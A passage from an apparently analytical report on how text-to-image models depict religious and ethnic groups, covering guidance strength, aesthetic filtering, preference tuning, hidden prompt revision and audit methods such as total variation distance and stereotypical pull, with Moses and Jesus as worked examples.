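| 50% | 98.5% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 44% |

Guidance therefore exaggerates whatever a prompt makes more common than usual, which isn't always the majority look. It should strongly exaggerate white beards and long robes for "Moses" and headscarves for "Muslim woman", because these features are rare in pictures generally. If the people a model draws without a prompt are mostly white, guidance should have less effect on the pale skin of "Jesus", and might even make the skin less pale. These are predictions from the formula, and the guidance studies discussed here didn't test religious prompts.

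Kim and colleagues did find this pattern for gender. They made 100 pictures for each of 33 occupations at five guidance strengths. On FLUX.2, the highest and lowest shares of women across those strengths differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points per occupation. Stronger guidance increased the share of men in 96% of cases for occupations that are mostly male in US workforce figures, but increased the share of women in only 40% of cases for mostly female ones.

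They attribute this to the model's unprompted pictures, which lean towards women, so guidance pushes towards men. Guidance made an occupation's pictures more male unless at least about 63% of them showed women to begin with. A smaller test of four racial groups on Stable Diffusion 3 also found large changes, with a range of about 20 points.

This may be one cause of the amplification that remained after Seshadri and colleagues matched training captions to prompts. Auditors can easily miss it because they mostly test a single guidance strength. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a direct test needs a full model run for every combination of prompt, strength and seed.

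#### Why real systems follow the formula only roughly

The system applies guidance to a noisy picture at every step, and the combined effect of these small pushes differs from applying the guidance formula to the finished picture. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly what happens in a simplified model where the pictures for a prompt form several clusters and the pictures without a prompt form a single broad cloud in the middle.

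In their model, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each cluster from the average. It also pulls the results towards a single picture, the one the system would produce from a starting noise of zero. The pull is limited, so variety shrinks but doesn't disappear. The team found both effects in large pretrained image models too.

Their equations give a milder answer for Moses. With two well-separated looks that differ along a single dimension, the white beard's share at strength 3 is

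Φ(√3 × Φ⁻¹(0.8)) ≈ 0.93

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The split is then about 93 to 7 instead of 98.5 to 1.5. The gap widens at higher strengths. At 7.5, the ideal formula allows one Moses without a white beard in about 33,000 pictures, compared with roughly one in a hundred in the simplified model. Real pictures differ in thousands of ways at once, so neither number is a forecast for a particular system.

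*Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes a narrowing, in which guided pictures move from the weaker clusters to the dominant ones midway through generation and then become more alike within each cluster. In experiments by Roos and colleagues, strong guidance made the usual colour more common than it was in the training data, while weak guidance could make it less common. So guidance can narrow the range of pictures towards a default, but a guided model doesn't always exaggerate the patterns in its training data.

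### Which pictures count as beautiful

Developers also narrow the range of pictures by choosing attractive ones. LAION's aesthetics predictor uses a picture's CLIP embedding to rate it from 1 to 10. LAION applied the predictor to the pictures with English captions in LAION-5B and published two sets, one of about 1.2 billion pictures that scored at least 4.5 and one of about 625,000 that scored at least 6.5. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected this way, and other researchers use the higher-scoring set to refine models.

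In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined which pictures reached an aesthetic score of 6.5. Pictures whose captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely than average to pass, and those whose captions mentioned Jews or Muslims were less likely. This is direct evidence that an aesthetic filter treats religious groups differently, but it doesn't show what the people in the pictures looked like or whether the filter changed how a model draws these groups.

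The filter also concentrated the sources. The 25 most common web domains supplied about 36% of the large collection but 52% of the top set. Many of these domains were sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work. If those artists mostly draw the goddess Durga or the archangel Michael in the same fantasy style, refining a model on the top set will train it on that style more often.

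The team then used the predictor to rate 249,351 pictures of objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher.

| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |

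Part of the gap arises because the predictor gave low scores to sculpture and other three-dimensional objects, which fill several of these departments. The result for medieval art matters because much of that art is Christian, and the predictor gives higher scores to realistic landscapes and portraits than to flat or abstract images, whatever their religion. A filter like this could keep a nineteenth-century oil painting of Jesus and remove a Byzantine icon or an Ethiopian church painting. That would push the default towards the realistic European type, but Taylor and colleagues did not test depictions of Jesus separately.

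Few people shaped this taste. About 60% of the pictures used to train the predictor came from an English-language photography contest site, whose users had rated them. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, of whom the 50 most active gave 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone. He said in a video that he chose its design by looking at the results and gave the three sources equal weight according to his "subjective taste".

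#### Tuning on human preferences

Many developers refine a finished model with human judgements. People compare two pictures for the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the image model so that its pictures score higher. If most raters choose the Moses they recognise, unusual versions would plausibly become rarer, but the direct evidence on ethnicity is mixed.

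Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, followed this process from the raters to the finished model. They tested video models, which developers often tune with reward models trained on still images. White people were the largest group in the preferred pictures of two widely used datasets, at 43% and 40%. These shares don't show that raters preferred white people, who may have been just as common in the rejected pictures.

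The reward models didn't simply inherit the pattern. For a request that mentioned only "a person", one gave its highest average scores to images of Middle Eastern people, another to images of Latino people and a third to images of East Asian people. The differences between groups were small in all three models.

Cai and colleagues then tuned the same video model with each of the three. They report every group's share as a difference from an even split. Their definition divides the even split among seven groups, but the published numbers add up only if it covers just the groups that appeared in the videos. Read that way, the results are:

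| Reward model used for tuning | White share | Groups that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 4 |
| HPSv2.0 | 87% | 2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 93% | 2 |
| PickScore | 88% | 5 |

Tuning with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1 removed the few Black and East Asian people from the output, while PickScore slightly increased the variety. Cai and colleagues describe HPSv2.1 as improving the balance between white and Black people, but on this reading the white share rose and Black people disappeared. So preference tuning can narrow a default, depending on the reward model. One of the 42 activities was praying, but the researchers didn't vary or record anyone's religion.

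### Hidden prompt revision

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the text encoder receives it, usually adding details about people, clothes, setting and light. People who use the web interface don't see the new version and generally can't turn this step off. Developers who use the programming interface can sometimes see the rewritten prompt, so outsiders have been able to study what the language model adds.

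The largest such study, *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026), introduces a benchmark named WORLDVIEW. It starts with 280 short English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", 20 in each of 14 subject areas. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote the prompts together to avoid assuming an American or Western European setting.

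The team then added a place to each prompt and translated it into a language used there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. There are 15 languages and 31 pairings of language and place, because some places have several languages and some languages are used in several places. The 280 original prompts and the 280 × 31 versions with a place make 8,960 prompts. Native speakers checked the translations.

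Urman and colleagues submitted all of them to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. DALL·E 3 and Imagen returned every revised prompt in English, so in those systems the language of the original request can affect the picture only by changing what the language model writes. About half of GPT-Image's revised prompts were in a language other than English.

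#### Markedness and flattening

The team's markedness score measures how far the revised prompt for a place differs in meaning from the revised prompt for the same scene with no place:

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e_c)

Here e₀ is the embedding of the revised prompt without a place, and e_c is the embedding of the revised prompt for context c. A score near 0 means that naming the place changed little. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland had the highest, with up to 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and the Middle Eastern and North African contexts were nearly as high. A high score can be appropriate, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. But the uneven scores suggest that when no place is named, the systems default to a setting that resembles the United States.

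The flattening score measures whether the language model adds the same few words to everything:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

To calculate the measure, the team listed the words that revision had added for each context and rated words highly if they were frequent for that context and rare for the others. Prevalence is the share of a context's added vocabulary that rates above the 75th percentile for that system. Spread is the share of a context's prompts that received at least one of that context's ten most distinctive words.

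The Swiss and Nordic contexts scored highest. Finland in Swedish scored 0.55, and all three Swiss languages scored above 0.48. Only 15 to 22% of the vocabulary added in these contexts was distinctive, but at least one of the top ten words, such as "snow" or "chalet", appeared in 77 to 96% of prompts. The US, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

A moderate flattening score doesn't rule out a stereotype. Some Arabic-speaking contexts scored only moderately, although their most distinctive words were as predictable as the Swiss ones. For Egypt they included "pyramid", "sphinx", "pharaonic" and "hieroglyph", so the revised prompts reduced a modern country to its ancient monuments. When the team asked DALL·E 3 in Arabic for a person doing sports in Egypt, the revised prompt described a runner beside the Nile with the pyramids in the background. The distinctive words for Mexico included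 "sombrero", "mariachi" and "cactus". The researchers identified these stereotypes by reading the word lists, so this part of the study relies on their judgement.

#### What it found about religion

Religion is one of the 14 subject areas, with 20 of the 280 prompts, but Urman and colleagues don't report its results separately, so the evidence comes from the words that revision added across all subjects. "Islamic" was among the ten most distinctive words for Saudi Arabia in all three systems, alongside "desert" and "thobe", a long robe for men. The researchers report that these words turned up in every subject area. "Orthodox" was in the top ten for Romania in all three systems and for Russia in two. "Temple" was in the top ten for India in DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image, and "mosque" for Egypt and Palestine in GPT-Image.

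The lists for the United States and the United Kingdom contain no religious words. The US list includes "suburban" and "skyscraper", and the UK list includes "pub" and "telephone". This resembles the older pictures in which Christians had no religious sign while other believers did. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few prompts about worship or holidays could put "temple" on a list, and the published lists don't show how often the word appeared in a prompt about transport or housing.

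WORLDVIEW also contains no sacred figures. If a language model revised "Moses" into a description of an old man with a white beard, a robe and two stone tablets, it would largely determine the picture before the image model ran. The image model's 80-to-20 split would then hardly matter, because the prompt would already specify a beard. Revision can also counter a default, as when DALL·E 3 rewrote "a family" for diversity, giving it an East Asian mother, a white father and children of three other ethnicities.

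#### Do the added words cause the stereotyped pictures?

The words and pictures could match because both models learned the same stereotypes. To test whether the revised wording itself changed the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image's revised versions to two open models without a revision step, SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev. They kept all other settings the same. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the team compared the descriptions. They used only English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, so that language couldn't affect the result.

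Revised prompts produced more marked pictures for all four countries in Flux and for all except India in SDXL. In Flux, the British flag appeared in about 40% of the UK pictures made from revised prompts, compared with 12% of those made from the originals. Deserts appeared in 14% of the Australian pictures made from revised prompts and in none of those made from the originals. In each model, revision made 13 to 15 words for such details significantly more common in the descriptions and only one or two less common.

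The pictures' average flattening score also increased, from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux. The size of this increase is uncertain because one of the scores behind the Flux average is 1.29, and each score is an average of two shares, which can't exceed 1.

India was a partial exception because the image models had their own stereotypes. With the original prompts, Flux drew bindis and dhotis, a traditional wrapped garment for men. Revision added other signs, including marigolds, rangoli (floor patterns often made for Hindu festivals) and the Taj Mahal, a Muslim emperor's tomb for his wife. Removing the revision step would therefore remove only some of the stereotypes in pictures of India. These results fit the complaint from Indian testers that "a religious Indian" produced only Hindu imagery.

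As expected, prompts that mention a flag produce more flags. The two open models drew far fewer of these signs when the prompt didn't ask for them. That doesn't show what DALL·E 3 or Imagen would draw without prompt revision, because their image models learned from different data. In the three commercial systems, an average of 33% to 46% of the most distinctive things in the pictures were already distinctive in the revised prompts. The rest probably came from the image model or from less distinctive words in the prompt.

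The team later ran a smaller test on Switzerland to separate the effect of revision from that of language. They compared pictures from three kinds of prompts: prompts in German, French or Italian; English prompts with "in Switzerland" added; and revised versions of those English prompts. Revision changed the pictures considerably even when the language stayed the same, adding details such as fondue and lederhosen. Nobody has repeated the test for Egypt or Saudi Arabia, so the causal evidence doesn't yet cover the contexts where revision added "mosque" and "islamic".

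Outsiders can do this kind of research only while companies reveal the revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include the image generator from xAI, the maker of Grok, but around March 2026 its interface began returning an empty field in place of the revised prompt.

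## How is the bias measured?

Anyone can request a few hundred pictures from a model and count what they show, even when the company reveals neither its training data nor its revised prompts. An auditor does this with prompts, labels and measures chosen in advance. Most audits use the finished pictures, but researchers also audit training data and revised prompts. For revised prompts, they use measures such as the markedness and flattening scores.

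An audit of one model's pictures of Moses could have seven steps:

1. Choose the figure and several wordings, such as "Moses", "a portrait of Moses" and "Moses on Mount Sinai".
2. Fix the model version and settings, and record them with the date.
3. Decide how many images to make for each wording, and keep all of them.
4. Label each image for the traits of interest, such as perceived ethnicity, beard and clothing.
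5. Choose a reference distribution, the mix of appearances to compare the images with.
6. Calculate a score.
7. Report how much the score could vary by chance.

It's best to choose the reference before generating any images, because an auditor who has already seen the results can easily, even unintentionally, pick the reference that gives the expected answer.

### Wordings, settings and sample size

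Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the measured bias. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used four wordings to ask GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic people. Face-analysis software classed 99% of them as men when the prompt was "a human being", but only 28% when it was "someone". The study did not test religion, but "Jesus", "Christ" and "Isa" (his name in the Qur'an) may also produce different pictures, so an auditor should try all three.

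A prompt's word order and language also affect the results. Shin and colleagues found that results could change when a modifier moved from before the main word to after it, so "black monk" and "monk who is black" should be treated as separate prompts. In Park and colleagues' test of photos, storyboards and comics, the commercial models produced stereotyped images 7.2 percentage points more often for Korean prompts than for English ones, averaged over all topics.

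The scene around a figure can also change a model's default depiction. For 300 subjects from all their topics, Dai and colleagues compared images from a plain template ("A photo of ...") with images of the same subjects in two different scenes. The template images poorly predicted how Stable Diffusion 3 drew the same subject in a scene. An auditor who tests only "a portrait of Moses" may therefore learn little about how the model draws Moses parting the sea.

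Guidance strength and the number of generation steps affect defaults, so the auditor has to record them where the system shows them. Balestrio left the commercial systems' settings alone, apart from the image size, because most users do the same. The results apply to the versions available on 28 January 2026, and companies update these models often.

The number of images needed per prompt depends on how many prompts the auditor can average over. Dai and colleagues needed only three per prompt because they had 1,831 scenes. For a single scene, results from two random seeds correlated at just 0.62, so an audit of one figure needs far more images per prompt. Balestrio made 400, and Mucher, Pham and colleagues made 100 in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026).

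Auditors should also report refusals, because if they drop them without saying so, they compare models on different sets of prompts. In Dai and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image returned no picture for about 30% of the prompts on religion. It refused "Brahmin people in a general social perception" with all three seeds.

### Ways of labelling the pictures

No labelling method can detect a faith that the picture doesn't show. Porikli and Porikli recorded a religion only when they could see signs of it. They looked for three problems: religious imagery when the prompt named no religion, too many or too few pictures of one religion, and certain characteristics associated with particular religions. Counting religious signs is enough to measure the first two, but the third also requires judging how the people in the pictures come across.

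| Method | What it can show about religion |
|---|---|
| Human raters | Symbols, clothing, mood and, if they know the tradition, mistakes in iconography |
| Trained classifier | Only the signs it has learned to recognise |
| Skin-tone measurement | No religion, but whether a figure's complexion fits a text or tradition |
| Questions to a vision-language model | Any visible symbol or garment that the auditor thinks to ask about |
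| Embedding similarity | How alike a group's members look, but not which features they share |

#### Human raters

Human raters can judge almost anything in a picture, but they are slow and often disagree. About fifty people described the paintings that Makimei and colleagues used for comparison. They disagreed about the age and gender of the figures, and even more about the mood.

Raters agree more when the question is narrow. Park and colleagues' raters only had to decide which of two people in a picture had the stereotyped role. In a trial on 390 images, Cohen's kappa was 0.98, which is almost perfect agreement. People can also follow a story, such as a comic that ended with an unfriendly Christian making peace with a Buddhist neighbour. A program that counts crosses would miss that ending.

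*ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) asked raters to tick the attributes they could see in each picture and draw a box around the evidence. The raters didn't know which nationality the prompt had named. In an audit of religion, such boxes would show whether a rater who ticked "Muslim" had relied on a headscarf or on the face.

Some errors are visible only to people who know the tradition being depicted. *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* mentions a pale Rama, which a rater who didn't know the Hindu scriptures would have had no reason to mark as an error.

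#### Classifiers and skin-tone measurement

A trained classifier can label images faster than people can, and it applies the same rule to every image. Balestrio used DeepFace, free software that finds a face and estimates the person's gender, race and age, but not religion. An auditor could train another program to find turbans, but this would not reliably identify Sikhs, because some Hindus and Muslims wear turbans too.

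Measuring skin tone avoids racial categories, but the software has to separate the colour of the skin from the colour of the light. Balestrio's program first corrected each picture's colours, using the brightest parts of the background as a reference for white. It then located the face and removed the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. It sorted the remaining pixels into four groups of similar colours and averaged the largest groups to reduce the effect of glare and deep shadow. Finally, it matched the average to the nearest colour on each of three scales, including the ten-tone Monk scale and the six-type Fitzpatrick scale.

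Matching colours requires measuring how different two colours look. Balestrio and Mucher et al. both used CIELAB, a colour system with one number for lightness (L\*, from 0 for black to 100 for white), one for red against green and one for yellow against blue. Distances between colours in this system roughly correspond to the differences people see.

Researchers designed these methods for photographs of ordinary people. Indian artists often paint Rama and Krishna blue, but the Monk scale contains only human skin tones, so the program would assign one of those to the picture. The auditor would do better to record the original CIELAB values. A long white beard and the golden light of a halo could also distort a measurement of Moses's skin.

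#### Vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer written questions about a picture, so the auditor can change the categories without training a new classifier. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one word for each person: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. That list has no Middle Eastern category, so it wouldn't work for images of Moses. The US census has traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white, so a Moses who looked Egyptian and one who looked Swedish could get the same label.

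Dai and colleagues had two models, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5.4, judge each image by choosing between two descriptions, in random order, or answering "neither". The judges weren't told what the prompt had requested. They gave the same answer for 77% of all images and opposite answers for only 0.8%. In most of the other disagreements, GPT-5.4 answered "neither". When the prompt for a religion scene didn't specify the trait, one judge answered "neither" for 55% of the images and the other for 69%. Questions about a visible object, such as a cross or a kippah, are therefore probably more reliable than questions about a person's faith.

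#### Embedding similarity

Auditors can also measure how alike a set of pictures is without labelling anyone's religion, because the prompts already define the groups. Mucher and colleagues calculate

homogeneity gap = average similarity within a group − average similarity to other groups

The calculation is done once with CLIP embeddings, which reflect the whole picture, and once with embeddings from face-recognition software. If the gap for pictures of rabbis were large with CLIP but small with the face embeddings, the likeness would come mainly from hats, clothes or settings, though the calculation can't show which.

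### One hundred pictures of Moses

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor makes 100 pictures of Moses with one model, and raters label 82 of the figures White, 14 Middle Eastern and 4 other.

The simplest measure is the share, here 82% White. A different hundred pictures would give a slightly different share, so the auditor should add an interval. The Wilson interval works well even for small samples and extreme shares:

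[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share, n is the number of images, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula gives an interval of about 73 to 88%. If 16 of 20 images showed a White Moses, the interval would be 58 to 92%, and for 328 of 400 it would be 78 to 85%. The formula assumes that the images are generated independently, so the interval would be too narrow for grids like DALL·E 3's monks.

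Entropy measures variety:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of category i. Entropy is 0 when every picture falls in one category and reaches its maximum, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 for three categories, when all the shares are equal. The Moses pictures score 0.82, about half the maximum. If 82 figures looked Middle Eastern and 14 looked White, the entropy would be exactly the same. It shows how uniform the pictures are but not whom they leave out.

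To measure whom they leave out, the auditor needs a reference distribution. Total variation distance adds up the differences between the model's shares P and the reference shares Q, and halves the sum:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The score runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no categories in common. It equals the smallest share of pictures that would have to change category for their distribution to match the reference.

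If the reference is a set of Western paintings in which 95% of the figures look White, 4% Middle Eastern and 1% other, the differences are 0.13, 0.10 and 0.03. Half their sum is 0.13, so 13 of the 100 pictures would have to change. Two other references give very different scores:

| Reference | White / Middle Eastern / other | TVD | Range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western paintings | 95 / 4 / 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.22 |
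| Equal shares | 33.3 / 33.3 / 33.3 | 0.49 | 0.40 to 0.55 |
| All Middle Eastern | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.91 |

The ranges come from Wilson intervals for the White share in the first two rows and the Middle Eastern share in the third. They don't overlap, so in this example the choice of reference matters much more than chance. The pictures are much closer to European art than to a Moses who looks as if he came from the region where the story takes place.

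None of the three references is neutral. A distance of zero from the paintings would mean that the model had reproduced their bias. The distance from equal shares depends on how finely the auditor divides people. If "other" were split into three categories, that distance would rise from 0.49 to 0.62 without any change in the pictures. The all-Middle-Eastern reference fits the setting of Exodus best, though it applies a modern category to an ancient story and counts any Black Moses as an error.

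Chance also raises the measured distance, because the distance can't be negative. A model that drew the three groups equally often would still score about 0.06 on average in samples of 100 pictures, so a distance that small is weak evidence of bias.

### Stereotypical pull

An auditor can avoid choosing an outside reference by comparing a model's pictures with each other. Jha and colleagues did this in 2024 and introduced the term "stereotypical pull" for a model's tendency to return to a stereotype when the prompt is neutral, or even when it specifies something else.

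They started from SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about nationalities. Three raters considered each of its 1,994 attributes, and the team kept the 385 that all three thought a picture could show. "Sombrero" passed and "kind" did not. Stable Diffusion 1.4 then drew people of 135 nationalities from three types of prompt, with 15 images for each prompt:

- default: "a Bangladeshi person"
- stereotyped: "a poor Bangladeshi person"
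- non-stereotyped: "a rich Bangladeshi person"

The team calculated the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each pair of sets. The pull is

S(default, stereotyped) − S(default, non-stereotyped)

For Israelis, the default pictures had a similarity of 0.917 to the stereotyped pictures and 0.879 to the non-stereotyped ones, a difference of 0.038. The stereotyped and non-stereotyped pictures had a similarity of 0.866 to each other. All three scores are high partly because they compare pictures of people of the same nationality, so the difference is more informative than the similarity scores themselves.

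The default pictures were closer to the stereotyped ones for 121 of the 135 nationalities. The exceptions included Moroccans, Lebanese and Japanese. For many African and Asian nationalities, the stereotyped and non-stereotyped pictures were also very similar. The model drew "a rich Bangladeshi person" much like "a poor Bangladeshi person", so explicitly asking for a rich person had little effect.

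Human raters checked the default pictures separately. On average, they were three times as likely to see an attribute from a nationality's list of stereotypes as a randomly chosen one. For Israelis the ratio was about 0.9, even though the embeddings showed a clear pull toward stereotypes. CLIP may have responded to features that the raters had no option to tick, and the random attributes may have happened to fit the pictures.

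ViSAGe covers nationality, but "religious" was one of its visual stereotypes for Indians, and Stable Diffusion's default images of Indians often matched it. An auditor could apply the method to a religious group by comparing images of "a Jewish man" with images of "a Jewish man in a black hat" and "a Jewish man in a baseball cap". One hat might change any picture more than the other, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with "a man" in place of "a Jewish man".

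### Asking for the stereotype and its opposite

Embeddings show whether two sets of pictures are alike, but not whether the model drew the requested trait. Dai and colleagues checked this directly in IMPLICIT-Bench, published in September 2026, using three prompts for each scene. For one religion scene, the prompts are "a person serving meals at a community charity event", a stereotyped version in which a Christian serves the meals, and an opposite version in which an atheist serves them.

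The scenes come from two older collections of stereotypes, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which mostly reflect American attitudes. A language model turned them into 4,705 sets of three prompts, and Qwen-Image drew each prompt three times. Two vision-language models then rated how strongly each picture showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. The researchers calculated the lean of the neutral picture as

lean = |neutral − opposite| − |neutral − stereotyped|

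Suppose the neutral picture scores 4, the stereotyped one 5 and the opposite one 1. The neutral picture is 3 points from the opposite one and 1 point from the stereotyped one, so the lean is 3 − 1 = 2, and a positive lean means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype. The researchers kept a scene if either judge gave it a positive average lean, which left 67 of the 226 scenes on religion.

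With neutral prompts, 52.5% of Qwen-Image's pictures showed the stereotype and 5.4% showed the opposite, according to Qwen3-VL. GPT-5.4 was more cautious but saw the same imbalance, at 37.0% and 3.5%. This selection built in part of the imbalance, so the results for explicit requests are more informative:

| Scenes | Stereotype requested and drawn | Opposite requested and drawn | Opposite requested, stereotype drawn |
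|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, all scenes | 72.0% | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| Qwen-Image, strongest defaults | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, strongest defaults | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

The "strongest defaults" are scenes where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype. When asked for the opposite in those scenes, Stable Diffusion 3 drew the stereotype more often than the opposite. These results combine eleven topics, so they don't show how large the gap is for religion.

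Of the designs used in the three 2026 audits, this one would transfer best to sacred figures. The prompts could be "Moses on a mountain", "Moses with a long white beard on a mountain" and "Moses with short dark hair and no beard on a mountain". The results would show the model's default depiction and how easily a user can override it. Because the prompt already names the figure, the judge would only have to recognise a beard. The same approach would work for prompts describing a Jewish man with and without a kippah.

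The auditor would first have to decide which traits count as stereotypes. Moses's stone tablets, for example, are established iconography. Believers and art historians could help separate such iconography from habits like giving him pale skin.

### Surnames, cities and census figures

Mucher and colleagues' method, published in November 2026, compares each prompt with its own reference distribution. It uses the idea of a proxy from US anti-discrimination law. A proxy is a trait other than race that correlates with it, such as a surname or neighbourhood. American courts and agencies have long accepted such evidence, for example when an employer rejects applicants with "ethnic" names.

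One study used 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames in prompts such as "a person with the last name Charles". Three models each generated 100 pictures per prompt, making 45,000 pictures in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the people in them, and the researchers calculated the total variation distance between those labels and US census figures for the same occupation, place or surname.

| Model | Average TVD, all prompts | Average TVD, surnames | Average lightness of people classed as Black |
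|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 0.302 | 48.0 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 0.299 | 50.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 0.523 | 31.5 |

Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census, partly because it produced many images of Asian people, but it also had the darkest and most varied skin tones. An auditor who used only one of these measures could rank it worst or best of the three models, depending on the measure. All three produced too few images of Black people, and Imagen 4 Fast produced only 172 in 15,000 pictures.

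The models did well with surnames that strongly suggest a national origin. "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim" all had distances below 0.1. The models did worse with "Charles", a surname that many Black Americans have, and drew too few Black people for it.

A model can match census data for a name and still draw nearly the same person each time. Flux Schnell had the most varied faces overall, but its pictures of Black people were unusually alike, with a homogeneity gap of 0.110. Imagen's faces were especially uniform for surnames such as Nguyen and Kim.

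The method would be harder to apply to religion. An auditor could use surnames such as Cohen, Khan and Singh, but the US census doesn't record religion. India's census counts Sikhs and Muslims, but not how many people wear turbans or headscarves. A picture of a bareheaded man from Amritsar could show a Sikh, a Hindu or a Christian, so the auditor would need a survey of what people there wear.

The prompts would also need to change. Mucher and colleagues asked for ID-style portraits with a neutral expression and a clean background, which makes faces easier to classify. That style would hide the altars, candles and robes that models often use to show religion.

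Pictures of a sacred figure can't be compared with a census population, but an auditor could still measure the homogeneity gap, for example with 100 pictures each of Moses, Abraham and Elijah. If the pictures of Moses were no more like each other than like those of the other two, the model would be producing the same generic prophet for all three. A large gap would mean that the model gives Moses a distinct look, which could be legitimate iconography, a stereotype or both.

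### Skin tone and ethnicity can give different answers

Balestrio's February 2026 test measured what two commercial models, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, draw when the prompt gives almost no detail. It used no reference distribution. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model generated 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200.

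DeepFace classed 95.9% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 96.9% of those in GPT's as white. It found no Black people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, which puts the true share below about 0.2% for these prompts, and 38 in GPT's. Gemini produced 94% women, while GPT produced 71% men. The prompts didn't mention religion, and nobody recorded religious signs in the pictures.

The skin-tone results suggest that the two models' defaults are not equally white. On the Monk scale, where 10 is darkest, Gemini's averages for the four prompts ranged from 4.2 to 5.1 and GPT's from 3.4 to 3.9. For "a person", 71% of Gemini's pictures fell into Fitzpatrick types III and IV, the middle of the scale, although DeepFace classed nearly all of Gemini's people as white. Make-up may explain some of the difference, because Balestrio noticed that the women often wore blush, which the program measured as skin.

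An auditor of sacred figures would therefore need both a skin-tone scale and a face classifier. A model could give Jesus a deep tan and leave his European features unchanged. His score on the Monk scale would move towards the olive-brown skin that historians consider typical of Judeans, but a face classifier might still label him white.

An auditor could use Balestrio's design for Jesus with very few changes. The auditor would replace the four words for a person with "Jesus", "Jesus Christ", "Jesus of Nazareth" and "Isa", generate 400 pictures for each, and compare the skin tone and perceived ethnicity of the figures. For Rama, the auditor could also compare the measured skin colour with the colour used in paintings that believers accept. The auditor would learn much less from pictures of "a Christian" or "a Muslim", since people of any skin tone can belong to either religion.

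## How far can the measurements be trusted?

"Middle Eastern" is probably the most important label in an audit of Moses or Jesus, and also one of the least reliable. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people 300 faces made by eight text-to-image models, 50 for each of six groups, and asked for their first impression of each person's race. An answer counted as correct if it matched the group in the prompt. The raters correctly labelled 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the White faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern, and Latino faces as Middle Eastern almost as often as Latino.

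The image models may have made some of these mistakes. If a model drew an Indian-looking face when asked for a Middle Eastern one, a rater who answered "Indian" described the picture correctly, but an auditor still has to label pictures like these.

Software also has trouble telling some ethnic groups apart. Wei and colleagues measured the distances between groups in the embeddings of FairFace, a common face classifier, relative to the spread within each group. White, Black and Asian faces were 6 to 7 units apart, while Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces were less than 0.5 apart. The team had already merged the last three groups into "Others" because FairFace did poorly on Latino and Indian faces in a set of real photographs, and they kept the merged category after this test. An image of Jesus that looked Judean would therefore fall into the same category as one that looked Mexican or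 Bengali.

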